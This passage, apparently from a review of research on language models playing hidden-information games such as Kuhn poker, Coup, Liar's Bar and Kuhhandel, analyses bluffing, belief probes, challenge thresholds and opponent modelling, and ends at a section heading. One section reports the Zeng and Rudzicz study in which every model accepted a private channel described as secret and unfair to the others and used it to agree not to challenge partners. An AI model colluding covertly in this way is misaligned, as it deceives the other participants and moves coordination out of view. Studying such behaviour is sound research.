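The researchers then tried to change the model's internal beliefs directly. In Kuhn poker, they shifted its activations in the direction that the probe associated with a higher opposing card, then compared its moves with those it made when the opponent really held such a card and played accordingly. In the two-move games, similar steering towards a different opponent's strategy brought the model's play closer to the target in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in Kuhn poker, the figure was only about 50 per cent.

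This might mean that the models hold accurate beliefs but make little use of them, or that the probe picks up only part of what drives a move, in which case changing that part alone would probably have little effect. The researchers regard both as a failure to use available information.

Their stronger evidence, which involves no steering, comes from the two-move games, where they calculated what each model would have earned by always playing the best response to its own internal belief. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. That figure may overstate the gap, because a model that put 99 per cent of its probability on the better move would still count as improvable. But the conclusion held when the researchers considered only each model's most likely move. The models would also have earned more by playing best responses to their stated beliefs.

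Part of the cause was a bias toward the label "A". Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a much lower one when it was labelled "B". Listing B first made no difference, so the preference was for the letter rather than the first option. Writing the model's internal belief into the prompt made its choices more balanced but did not reliably raise payoffs. An experimenter could check for a similar bias in a card game by renaming the moves, since a preference for the word "bet" would look the same as a tendency to bluff.

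An agent can also choose a good move without an accurate belief. In one version of the two-move games, the opponent could be one of two types with different payoffs. The probe could barely identify the opponent's type, yet Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first working out the type.

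Newer models did better. In almost all the tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason before they answer, stated much more accurate beliefs than the models without reasoning, though the researchers could not examine their activations. GPT-5.4 mini, tested without reasoning, came close to acting on its stated beliefs in games with two moves, where a best response to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of trials. In games with three moves, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent.

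### Overconfidence in a board game

A model can also act in line with its belief and fail because it is far too sure of that belief. Evidence for this comes from *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), which used a variant of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and, in the same reply, gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal.

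Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of a piece it had considered more than 50 per cent likely to be royal, but only one of those pieces was royal. The captures were consistent with the model's beliefs, since each would probably have won the game if those beliefs had been accurate, but the model was overconfident. When secret transfers were possible, its stated probabilities across all turns were less accurate than assigning equal probability to each of the opponent's pieces.

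Other models were right more often. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. With so few captures, the only clear difference is between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10 captures when it had more room to reason, but 10 captures are too few to tell whether the extra room helped.

Finding the royal piece may have been close to impossible. Joshi found that once transfers had begun, no prediction method reliably beat an even guess, including a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. This difficulty may explain the model's wrong guesses, but it doesn't justify the model's certainty about them. Flash-Lite also ranked last of 15 models in a separate test of general overconfidence, so hidden information may not be the main reason for its errors.

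Most of the model's captures had nothing to do with the royal piece. On turns when it had named at least two suspects, 74 per cent of its captures were of a piece it had not named. In one game, it gave two pieces probabilities of 70 and 20 per cent of being royal, then captured a third, to which it had given no chance, for ordinary tactical reasons. The third piece was royal, and the model won.

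## Counting false claims and challenges in elimination games

In Coup, a program that can see the cards can count false claims exactly. But the counts can mislead, because they depend on the cards, the opponents and the length of the game as well as on the model.

### What to count

Players who survive longer make more claims, so an experimenter should count false claims per opportunity. In Coup, a player with fewer than ten coins has an opportunity to lie on every turn, because the Duke, the Captain and the Ambassador all have powers that are free to use, and a player with two cards must lack at least one of them. Blocks create more opportunities. When one of six players takes foreign aid, each of the other five can claim to have a Duke. It makes sense to count actions and blocks separately, because a model might lie readily to save a card but rarely to gain coins. In the two-player Bluff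 games of *The Point of No Return*, players also have an opportunity to lie on every turn, and they are never forced to because they may pass.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison of how often two models lie. Suppose a quiet model claims a character on 5 of its 20 turns and lies in 4 of those claims, while a busy model makes a claim on all 20 turns and lies in 8. The quiet model lies in 80 per cent of its claims and the busy one in 40 per cent, but the rates per turn are 20 per cent and 40 per cent.

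How often a player makes false claims also depends on their cards. A player with a Duke can honestly take three coins turn after turn, while a player with two Contessas has to lie to use any power on their own turn. In a short experiment, some models will be luckier with their cards. The most useful figures are therefore how often a model claims each character when it holds that character and how often it does so when it doesn't. An opponent would need the same two rates to judge a claim. CoupVisor, Huynh's advice program, assumes they are 85 and 15 per cent. If a model claimed the Duke on 60 per cent of its turns whatever its cards, an opponent could learn nothing from those claims about whether it held a Duke.

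The usual measure of successful bluffing is the share of false claims that nobody challenges, but an opponent may keep quiet without believing the claim. Researchers should compare this share with the share of true claims that nobody challenges. If both are 90 per cent, the opponents either cannot tell lies from honest claims or don't act on the difference. A model can also raise its success rate by lying only when a challenge is very unlikely, which may be good judgement or excessive caution.

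Challenge accuracy depends on how often the other players lie. If 60 per cent of claims are false, a player who challenges at random will be right 60 per cent of the time. In 500 simulated games, Huynh scored the program's advice by F1, which combines the share of recommended challenges that were right with the share of lies caught. The score averaged 0.56 against mostly aggressive opponents and 0.28 against mostly honest ones. Accuracy should be reported with the share of lies caught, because a player who challenges only when all three copies of the claimed character are face up will always be right but will miss almost every lie.

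Finishing place is a rough measure of overall skill. It is better than the number of rounds survived, because some conditions make games longer for everyone, but a player may finish second because nobody thought it worth attacking. The recorded cause of elimination usually covers only the last card lost. A player who loses one card through a failed bluff and then the other to a coup is logged as eliminated by a coup. Experimenters should record the cause of every lost card and keep failed bluffs separate from mistaken challenges.

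### The Coup experiment

Imran tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 six-player games. In the standard set-up, each model took one seat. The prompt in every game stated that bluffing was allowed, and in some games the models could talk to the other players.

All six models made false claims. GPT-5 won the most games, both with and without talk, and its challenges were the most accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had some upset wins, and Flash seems to have beaten GPT-5 mini when the models could not talk. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to bluff overall. The GPT-5 and Gemini models bluffed more successfully than the Claude models, and none of Claude Opus 4's bluffs succeeded in games with talk. Across all models, bluffs were 7.4 per cent more likely to succeed without talk.

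These results come without confidence intervals, and the sample is small. If half of the games had talk, a model of average strength would be expected to win four or five of those 26 or so games, but anything from one to eight wins would not be unusual. Even if the 7.4 per cent difference means percentage points, and about 70 per cent of bluffs usually succeed, each condition would need roughly 300 bluffs, or about twelve per game, for the difference to reach two standard errors. If Claude Opus 4 tried ten bluffs and all of them failed, its true success rate could still be about a quarter.

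When several models wanted to challenge the same claim, the program picked one at random and left the others out of the count, which adds more noise. Imran acknowledges this and recommends counting the others too.

Some of the explanations in the write-up contradict each other. Games with talk lasted one or two rounds longer. Imran infers in one passage that talk made the models less aggressive, but suggests in another that they played more conservatively in games without talk, which would have made those games longer. Imran also reports far more failed bluffs with talk and concludes that talk led to more honest play. But more failed bluffs are not evidence of fewer bluffs, and the models' bluffing rates showed no consistent change.

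A simpler explanation is that talk gave opponents more information. After one failed challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that both its cards were Assassins. Anyone who remembered this would have known that its next claim to be a Duke or a Captain was false. Such disclosures would make bluffs fail more often even if the models lied at the same rate. Khoj, which hosts the study, has published the game engine, prompts and raw logs, so other researchers can test this explanation and calculate the missing intervals.

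### How sure a challenger must be

A toy model shows why many bluffs should go unchallenged. Suppose a player's chance of winning equals their share of the cards still in play. At a full table of six, each player holds 2 of the 12 cards and has a 16.7 per cent chance. A player who challenges a lie removes one of the liar's cards, which raises the challenger's chance to 2 in 11, or 18.2 per cent. A player who challenges a true claim loses a card, and their chance falls to 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent.

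The challenger therefore gains 1.5 percentage points if right and loses 7.6 if wrong, which is five times as much. A challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger is at least 83 per cent sure that the claim is false.

The same calculation works for any number of cards. If the challenger holds *a* of the *C* cards in play, a correct challenge gains *a*/(*C* − 1) − *a*/*C*, and a mistaken one loses *a*/*C* − (*a* − 1)/(*C* − 1). The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability that the claim is true is *a*/*C*, which is also the challenger's chance of winning the game. A player should therefore challenge only if the claim is less likely to be true than that. With two equal players left, the challenger needs to be 50 per cent sure of a lie.

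At a full table, this makes an opening claim to be the Duke almost completely safe. Before considering the claim, a player who has no Duke should put the chance that a given opponent has one at 42 per cent. Even if that opponent claims the Duke at the start of every game, the claim is false only 58 per cent of the time, well below the required certainty of 83 per cent. The toy model ignores the three coins at stake. If seven coins are worth one card, as in the price of a coup, the required certainty falls to about 78 per cent, so the claim is still safe.

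The target of an attack has more reason to challenge. Under the published rules, a player who wrongly challenges an assassin loses one card for the challenge and another to the assassination. At a full table, a target who accepts the assassination has 1 of the 11 cards players still hold, one who correctly challenges it has 2 of 11, and one who wrongly challenges it is out. The target therefore needs to be only 50 per cent sure that the claim is false to justify a challenge. A target with one card left loses nothing by challenging, since accepting the assassination would also eliminate it.

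Steals involve much smaller stakes. A player who falsely claims a Captain to block a steal saves two coins, which is two sevenths of a card if a card is valued at the seven coins a coup costs, but loses a whole card if caught. The bluff is worthwhile only if the chance of a challenge is below 22 per cent. If five opponents decide independently, each must challenge less than one time in twenty. Imran noticed that Claude Opus 4 often tried this bluff when the odds were poor. In one printed example, it had five coins and tried to block a steal with a false Captain, and Claude Sonnet 4 challenged it successfully with only one card left.

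The toy model leaves out deterrence. If nobody ever challenged, everyone could take three coins every turn. A player who sometimes makes a slightly unprofitable challenge may gain later because opponents lie less, though everyone at the table would share that benefit.

### Checking the models' arithmetic

Imran prints several reasoning traces that state probabilities but does not check whether those probabilities were right. The table compares four of them with the probabilities obtained by counting cards. The next column also treats the claim as evidence, using the 85 and 15 per cent rates that Huynh assumes. The last column gives the challenger's share of the cards. In the toy model, a challenge is worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is true is below that share.

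| Claim | Model's figure | Counting cards | With the claim as evidence | Challenge only below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambassador in a two-card hand (GPT-5) | 37% | 42% | 81% | 33% at most |
| Duke in a one-card hand (GPT-5) | 75% | 75% | 94% | 50% |
| Ambassador in a two-card hand (GPT-5 mini) | 49% | 49% | 85% | 20% |
| Duke in a one-card hand (GPT-5 mini) | 27% | 30% | 71% | 12.5% |

GPT-5's figure of 37 per cent for an Ambassador (1 − 66/105) is right only if all 15 cards are unseen. But GPT-5 held a Contessa and had already lost another card, which was not an Ambassador. With 13 cards unseen, the chance is 42 per cent, and it would be higher if other players had lost cards. Despite the error, GPT-5 was right not to challenge, because it had one card and its opponent had two, so its share was at most a third.

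The 75 per cent for a Duke is exactly right, because ten cards were face up and GPT-5 held the last Assassin, which left three Dukes and a Contessa unseen. More importantly, GPT-5 noticed that letting the Duke claim pass guaranteed a win, whatever card the opponent held. It had six coins, so it could take one coin on its next turn and launch a coup on the turn after, before its opponent could afford one. Any claim to steal or assassinate would certainly have been a lie, since all the Captains were face up and the opponent could not have an Assassin.

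GPT-5 mini also calculated its 49.1 per cent correctly, but wrongly concluded that a 50.9 per cent chance of the claim being false slightly favoured a challenge. That rule suits a game with two equal players. Only two cards were face up, so at least five players were still in the game, and GPT-5 mini held 2 of the 10 cards in play. It needed to be 80 per cent sure that the claim was false, or about 62 per cent sure counting the two coins at stake. It also ignored the claim itself as evidence that its opponent held the character, though the opponent's earlier claims to be a Captain and a Duke count somewhat against a third.

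In another game, GPT-5 mini estimated a 27 per cent chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Duke. The correct figure was 30 per cent, but GPT-5 mini did not exclude its own Captain from the unseen cards. It then gave its risk of losing a challenge as 73 per cent. A challenger loses when the claim is true, so by its own estimate the risk was 27 per cent. It declined to challenge, which was the right decision because it held only one of the eight cards in play, although its reasoning was wrong.

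Both Claude models wanted to challenge Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim to have a Duke. They argued that it was unlikely to have one because other players had already shown Dukes and shuffled them back into the deck. This argument has some merit, since a Duke that another player has shown cannot be the card Gemini was holding at the time. Counting cards from either Claude model's position gives a 33 per cent chance that Gemini had a Duke, but if Gemini had kept the same card throughout, the chance could have been as low as 14 per cent. Allowing for the claim raises even that lower figure to 49 per cent, and each Claude model held a quarter of the cards, so neither should have challenged. The program randomly chose Claude Opus 4 to make the challenge, and it lost a card when Gemini showed its Duke. Claude Sonnet 4 had made the same mistake, but its challenge record was unaffected.

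The printed state of that game also lists 12 cards in hands or face up and only 2 in the deck, one short of 15. This may be a display error, but it is worth checking before reusing the program, because a missing card would make even correct card counting slightly wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's argument for falsely claiming a Contessa to block an assassination depends on the program's rules. The model reasoned that it would lose one card whether it did nothing or was caught bluffing, so a bluff could not make things worse. Under the published rules, which Huynh sets out in an appendix, a player caught falsely claiming a Contessa loses two cards, one for the challenge and one to the assassination. Neither set of rules in Imran's write-up mentions a double loss, so the reasoning may have been right for the game as programmed.

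If the published rules applied and Gemini had two cards, the bluff would be worthwhile only if the chance of a challenge was below about 50%. Gemini rated a challenge very unlikely because its attacker had only one card left. But other players can also challenge a block, and some of them may have had more than one card left, so they could have lost a challenge without being eliminated.

### CoupVisor's challenge rule

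CoupVisor's threshold for challenging also rises with the number of players, but less than the toy model's. The table shows how sure a challenger must be that a claim is a lie when all players have two cards. The CoupVisor figures are for an ordinary claim, such as taking three coins as the Duke, before adjusting for coins or the user's risk tolerance.

| Players left | Toy model | CoupVisor |
|---|---|---|
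| 6 | 83% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% |

The program challenges a claim that blocks a steal only if it is at least 80 per cent certain that the claim is false. For a claim to hold an Assassin or a Contessa, the threshold is 65 per cent. Huynh intended the program to be more cautious when the challenger has only one card left, but the printed code checks the claimant's cards instead of the challenger's.

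CoupVisor estimates whether a claim is true by giving 70 per cent of the weight to a card count and 30 per cent to a belief based on the player's past claims. The card count treats all 15 cards as unseen unless copies of the claimed character are face up, much as GPT-5 did when it got 37 per cent. For a two-card hand, the count alone adds 0.7 × 37, or about 26 percentage points, to the estimate. With four or more players, the threshold for challenging an ordinary claim is 25 per cent, so the program never recommends a challenge while all three copies are hidden, however much the player has lied, unless someone has seven coins or the user chooses the aggressive setting.

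The published results come from an earlier version of the rule, which had the opposite fault of recommending too many challenges. Among 2,670 challenged claims in the simulated games, it recommended challenging a true claim in 942 cases (35.3 per cent) and missed a false one in 96 (3.6 per cent). Huynh traced this to the program repeatedly multiplying its evidence. In one case it gave a true claim about a 2 in 10<sup>34</sup> chance of being true. Huynh expects the current version to recommend too many challenges as well, but the formula rules that out for early claims by players with two cards.

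A rule of never challenging matched the better outcome in 82 per cent of decisions, compared with 57 per cent for the program's advice. Most claims in the simulator were true, and Huynh warns against concluding that challenges are harmful. But the comparison probably makes the advice look better than it is, because it treats a missed lie and a mistaken challenge as equally bad, while in the toy model the mistaken challenge is five times as bad at a full table. If 18 per cent of the 2,670 claims were false, the program caught nearly 400 lies, and only about three in ten of its recommended challenges were right. The simulated opponents also followed fixed styles, so they did not start lying more when nobody challenged them.

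### How much lying helps

A high rate of false claims is not evidence of skill at Coup. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents to play three-player Coup against earlier versions of themselves. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. They kept separate estimates of the future rewards from winning and from getting away with lies, so after training the researchers could change how much weight the agents gave to the rewards from lying.

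Keane and colleagues did this with an agent trained only to win, and had it play 5,000 games at each setting. When they penalised lying, the agent almost stopped lying and its win rate hardly changed. When they rewarded lying, it won less often. Even a modest reward led it to lie in up to 70 per cent of its actions, and larger rewards raised that share further. They suggest that lying helps in only a few situations, so an agent pushed to lie more has to do it where the risk is too great.

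However, the opponents in these games could not adjust. An opponent who knew that a player never lied would never challenge them, and could infer their cards from every claim. The result shows only that honesty was a small disadvantage against these particular agents, not that it is close to the best strategy. It also suggests that a language model that rarely lies in Coup may not be playing badly.

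### Other games with claims and challenges

In Liar's Bar, each player places one to three cards face down and claims that they match the table's target rank. Only the next player may challenge, and whoever loses the challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, ran this game with four seats and open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in sequences of 50 games repeated with three random seeds.

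Under normal conditions, players bluffed 43.9 per cent of the time and challenged 97.6 per cent. A player who challenges almost every claim catches nearly every lie without having to tell which claims are false. If opponents bluffed at about the same rate, more than half of these challenges were mistaken. The bluffing was also poor, because a bluff has little chance of success when the next player will almost certainly challenge it.

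From the twentieth game on, Zeng and Rudzicz offered pairs of players a private message channel, describing it as secret and unfair to the others. All four models accepted every time. Among players with the channel, the challenge rate fell to 30.7 per cent, while the bluffing rate rose only to 51.4 per cent. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of the private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. These players would have looked like better bluffers from the public record alone, but many of their bluffs succeeded because of an agreement and not because anyone believed them.

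*Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games*, another experiment with Liar's Bar, found that open models have distinct styles of play. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B changed their strategies when they could see the full history and talk to each other, mainly because of the talk. Since talk can affect both lying and challenging, experimenters should report the two conditions separately, as Imran did.

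False claims have to be counted differently in Liar's Dice and Liar's Poker. A player bids on how many dice or digits of one value all the players hold together, for example "five fours", and the next player raises the bid or challenges it. The bidder sees only their own dice or digits, so a false bid may be an honest guess. It is a bluff only if the bidder's own hand gives it little support. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an agent trained for Liar's Poker won 55 per cent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3, about three standard errors above half. The language models played deterministically and did not adapt to the history of the game. Hidden offers of money in Kuhhandel, the game in *Cattle Trade* (2026), are even less like claims that someone can check.

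A game with no lying can also be useful for testing deduction. In the Da Vinci Code, players guess the numbers on each other's hidden tiles, which are arranged in ascending order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Da Vinci Code*, found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning won 58.5 per cent of its games against a simple baseline program, significantly more than the language models they tested. A model that does badly at this game may challenge badly in Coup because it cannot keep track of the cards, even if it judges other players well.

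*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, with ten models playing 22 games. Four involved bluffing: Coup, Liar's Dice, Skull and Sheriff of Nottingham. In Skull, players lay flowers or a skull face down and bid on how many flowers they can turn over. Each model played 54 to 56 rounds of each bluffing game against the other models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

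GPT-5 mini came first in the bluffing games with a rating of 1082, followed by GPT-4o with 1055. Gemma 3 4B was third with 1019 (95 per cent interval 998 to 1040), while Gemma 3 27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters, was last with 954 (935 to 972). These intervals do not overlap, so the smaller Gemma model is probably better at these games. But the differences in strength were small. The 128-point gap between first and last means GPT-5 mini would finish ahead of Gemma 3 27B about two times in three. In the games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, the best model would beat the worst about five times in six.

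Sheriff of Nottingham gives the clearest evidence that a model may let a suspicious claim go unchallenged for reasons other than believing it. Merchants declare the contents of a bag and may offer the sheriff a bribe not to open it. In the games run by He and colleagues, 85 per cent of bags that came with a bribe held contraband, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Yet GPT-5 mini inspected 20 per cent of bags with a bribe and 36 per cent of those without, while GPT-4o inspected 29 and 69 per cent respectively.

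Taking the bribe earned the sheriff an average of 3.96 gold pieces, compared with 3.16 for inspecting the bag. But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 pieces relative to the sheriff, and the final ranking depended on who had the most gold. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model and the weakest overall, inspected 84 per cent of the bags that came with a bribe and finished first in this game.

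## Testing whether an agent adapts to its opponents

To win more than equilibrium play would against an opponent who makes predictable mistakes, a player has to learn the opponent's habits from past hands (opponent modelling) and then depart from equilibrium play to profit from them (exploitation).

### An opponent who folds too often

Equilibrium play merely breaks even against two of the flawed Kuhn poker players that Murgoci and colleagues wrote. One is the "nit", which bets or calls only with the king and otherwise checks or folds.

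If the first player has the jack, the nit is equally likely to have the queen or the king, and a check loses one chip against either. A bet wins one chip when the nit folds a queen and loses two when it calls with a king, for an average loss of half a chip. The first player should therefore bet every jack, whereas an equilibrium player bets at most a third of them. Bluffing is even better for the second player. If the nit checks, it does not have the king, so a bet with the jack always wins.

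The other adjustment is to fold every queen to a bet, since the nit bets only kings. Together the two changes earn a quarter of a chip per hand over both seats, with a sixth of a chip coming from betting every jack and a twelfth of a chip from folding the queens.

A model needs many hands to notice such a fault. When the first player bets a jack or a king, an equilibrium opponent has the queen half the time and calls with a third of those queens, so the first player should see a queen after one bet in six. The chance that an equilibrium opponent shows no queen in 17 such bets is less than 5 per cent. A first player who bets every king and a third of jacks needs about 38 hands in that seat to make 17 bets. Sessions of ten or twenty hands may therefore end before the model has had a fair chance to notice the fault.

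Exploitation also carries a risk. A first player who bets every jack will lose heavily if the opponent starts calling with every queen.

### Building the test

The opponent should be a program with fixed, published probabilities for every move, because the experimenter can then calculate the best response and what it earns. Raw profit is misleading for the same reason as challenge accuracy in Coup, which is that both depend on how bad the opponents are. For example, one of the Kuhn players never bets and folds to every bet. Equilibrium play wins 0.14 chips per hand from it and the best response wins a full chip. A better score is the share of the available gain that the model captures:

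(model's profit − equilibrium profit) ÷ (best-response profit − equilibrium profit)

The experimenter should add a second opponent with the opposite fault, because a model that always bets a jack would do well against the nit without adapting to it. The second opponent could be a "calling station", which calls an opening bet with every queen and king, so that each bluff with a jack loses an extra chip. A model that adapts will bluff more against the nit than against the calling station.

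The experimenter should also run the same match with and without a record of earlier hands. Murgoci and colleagues did this with AlphaExploitem, a neural network (not a language model) that they trained to read such a record. Against seven flawed Kuhn players, it won about 0.38 chips per hand with the record and 0.09 without. Equilibrium play would have won 0.08 and best responses 0.41, so with the record the network achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain over equilibrium play. Another test opponent switches between reckless betting and constant folding every 50 hands, which penalises a player who keeps relying on an outdated impression.

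A model can predict its opponent's moves correctly and still fail to adapt to them. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test whether models understand other minds, describes open models playing 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chose rock. The models soon predicted rock but kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests predicting an opponent separately from acting on the prediction, using a repeated hide-and-seek game. It scores the models' forecasts on identical recorded histories, and in other runs tells the models what kind of opponent they face. If a model still plays badly with that information, poor inference can't be the only cause.

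*SAGE* (2026) presents an agent for Goofspiel, a bidding card game, that starts from equilibrium advice and departs from it after identifying the opponent's type. In one case, the advice was to bid 1 with 91 per cent probability for a prize worth 1. The agent had identified its opponent, with near certainty, as one that always bid the value of the prize, so it bid 2 and won.

### Prompting GPT-4 to think about its opponent

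Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at opponent modelling with prompts alone in *Suspicion-Agent*. They had GPT-4 play Leduc hold'em with a record of its earlier games against the same opponent, including the cards that opponent had held. They prompted GPT-4 to describe what the opponent tended to do with each card, give a probability for each card the opponent might now hold, draw up several plans, and predict how the opponent would respond to each plan. In the fullest version, they also prompted it to consider how its own play looked to an opponent who could see only its moves.

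The table shows the chips won over 100 games against three trained programs and a CFR+ solver, along with the solver's own results.

| Opponent | Suspicion-Agent with GPT-4 | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | +142 | +21 |
| DQN | +45 | +8 |
| DMC | +24 | +15 |
| CFR+ | −22 | – |

An agent that exploits weak opponents should win more from them than the solver does and lose a little to the solver itself, as this agent did. But a total over 100 games of Leduc has a standard error of roughly 40 chips, so only the win over NFSP is clear. Against the three trained programs combined, the agent won 167 chips more than the solver did, which is about 1.7 times the standard error of that difference.

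Guo and colleagues also point out that the agent raised more against CFR+, which often folds weak hands, and least against DQN, which never folded. That would be sensible adaptation, but a player with one fixed strategy will also raise at different rates against different opponents, because they lead it into different situations. For instance, an opponent who raises constantly leaves it fewer chances to raise.

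The prompts about the opponent's mind seemed to help. Without them, the agent lost 72 chips to DMC and 89 to CFR+. The full version won 24 chips from DMC and lost 22 to CFR+. However, CFR+ plays close to equilibrium and has almost nothing to exploit, so the 67-chip improvement against it must be due to luck or better play in general. The improvement against DMC could have the same cause. Every version of the prompt used the record of earlier games, so the experiment does not measure how much that record contributed.

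### Switching memory on and off

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) made memory the main variable. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played no-limit hold'em against each other in sessions of 100 hands. In half of the sessions, each agent could keep a file of notes between hands. The agents also received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without, which gave four conditions with five sessions each.

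Language models then graded the notes on a scale from 0 (nothing about particular opponents) to 5 (a note about what an opponent thinks of the writer). All ten sessions with notes contained some opponent modelling, and the ten without notes scored zero. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for opponent modelling.

Lin and Hou's design almost guaranteed this result, because they graded the agents' notes and had told the other agents not to write any. An agent that modelled its opponents without writing anything down would have scored zero. The same problem probably affects their count of bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold, which was also zero without notes. Simple bluffs, which did not require such a prediction, occurred in 25 and 16 per cent of hands in the two conditions with notes and in 14 and 20 per cent in the two without. Lin and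 Hou also state that the agents without notes had equivalent information about the game in their context, so the experiment tested note-taking more than access to past hands. The modelling was also not entirely spontaneous, because even the agents without strategy advice were told to track their opponents.

Agents with notes did play differently. They followed a standard cautious chart for starting hands in about two thirds of their decisions, compared with nearly four fifths for agents without notes. But the chart is too cautious for three players, so departing from it might help against any opponent. The notes were also not reliably accurate. Of 56 descriptions of an opponent's habits, 31 were right about the direction in which that opponent differed from the table average, a result that random guessing could produce. The agents were copies of the same model, so there may have been few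 differences to find.

Singla and colleagues measured the effect of memory on winnings in Poker Arena. The main contest had 50 sessions of 20 hands each, or 1,000 hands in total, though the abstract refers to "50 sessions of 1,000 hands". Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 of the 50 sessions and gained the most chips. For the memory test, they ran ten pairs of ten-hand sessions with three of the seven models. In each pair, the model started one session with notes from an earlier tournament and the other without notes. The table gives the average change in chips per session, from a starting stack of 1,000.

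| Model | With old notes | Without | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.09 |

Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 used the notes well, Kimi K2 relied on them too much, and Claude was largely unaffected. But none of the differences is statistically significant, and Claude's has the smallest p-value of the three, so the data don't support singling out Claude as unaffected. The notes may also have described the wrong players. The program hid the models' identities behind aliases that stayed the same within a session, and a note about an alias would be useless if that alias belonged to a different model in the next tournament.

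Poker Arena also scores models on reading opponents, and Grok 4 came first with 0.46 out of 1. Half of the score measures how much a model's mix of moves varies from one opponent to another, and this half can include opponents with as few as 20 recorded decisions. With so few decisions, the mix will vary by chance, so even a model that played the same way against everyone would score above zero.

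In Google's *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models each played 20,000 hands of heads-up hold'em against every other model, in blocks of 100. Within a block, the models saw the full history, and the program revealed both players' cards after every hand to speed up learning. The prompt instructions were to play near equilibrium by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands and beating all nine opponents.

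Grok 4 came third with 27 bb/100, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won heavily against weak opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 per cent of their matches. This could be skilled exploitation, or just a very aggressive style that happens to work against weak players. Because the models always had the history, the results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The published logs could be used for a partial check. If Grok 4 learned about GPT-5 mini during a block, it should have won more in the last 50 hands than in the first 50, unless GPT-5 mini was learning just as fast.

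### Hidden money in Cattle Trade

An opponent's money can matter as much as their habits. In *Cattle Trade*, Robert Müller and Clemens Müller had language models play Kuhhandel, a card game in which four players collect sets of four animals over 50 to 60 turns. Players buy animals at auction or challenge another player for an animal of a kind they both have. The challenger offers money cards face down. The target can either take the money without looking and give up the animal, or counter with a hidden offer. If the target counters, the two players swap offers, and whoever offered more takes the contested animal, or two if both players have at least a pair.

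Some money cards are worth nothing, and a challenger who offers only those is bluffing. The bluff works if the target accepts, but a counter of ten coins beats it. If the offer is genuine, that counter costs the target only ten coins more than accepting. The better players spent 600 to 750 coins on each set of four animals, or at least 150 per animal, so winning an animal instead of losing one is worth about 300 coins. A ten-coin counter is therefore better than accepting if more than about one offer in thirty is worthless.

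Every player in the study bluffed more often than that. TrackerAgent, a simple program that keeps count of everyone's cards and money, never accepted an offer. The language models accepted between 26 and 51 per cent of the offers they faced, though they may sometimes have had no coins left to counter with.

The study covered 242 games with seven inexpensive language models on low reasoning settings and three simple programs. In the 98 games used for the main ranking, Gemini 3 Flash won 73 per cent of its games, compared with 25 per cent for an average player. TrackerAgent, one of the simple programs, came second with 54 per cent, ahead of the other six models. SetRaceAgent, a program that only tries to complete sets, ranked above five of the models. The order at the top is somewhat uncertain because of luck and the choice of opponents.

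Overpaying separated the models more clearly than bluffing did. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which came last, bid two and a half times the value of a complete set for a single card. It scored 0.23 points per coin spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. In one auction, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding.

The two best language models bluffed with worthless offers least often, in 7 and 9 per cent of their challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so in 26 per cent. An earlier version of *Cattle Trade*, based on 33 games, concluded that pure bluffing strategies do badly. But TrackerAgent bluffed in 27 per cent of its challenges and still came second, so choosing the right opponent to bluff probably matters more than how often an agent bluffs.

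In the logs, Gemini 3 Flash made worthless offers to opponents who had run out of money and offers of 500 coins or more to rich ones. A target with no money cannot beat a worthless offer, and the challenger wins after three ties, so such an offer is hardly a bluff. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, mistakenly challenged for a goose when it had no money itself. Adjusting offers this way requires tracking what opponents can afford, which is different from learning how they tend to play. All the models kept notes throughout, so the study cannot show whether the notes helped.

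### Adaptation or just a longer prompt

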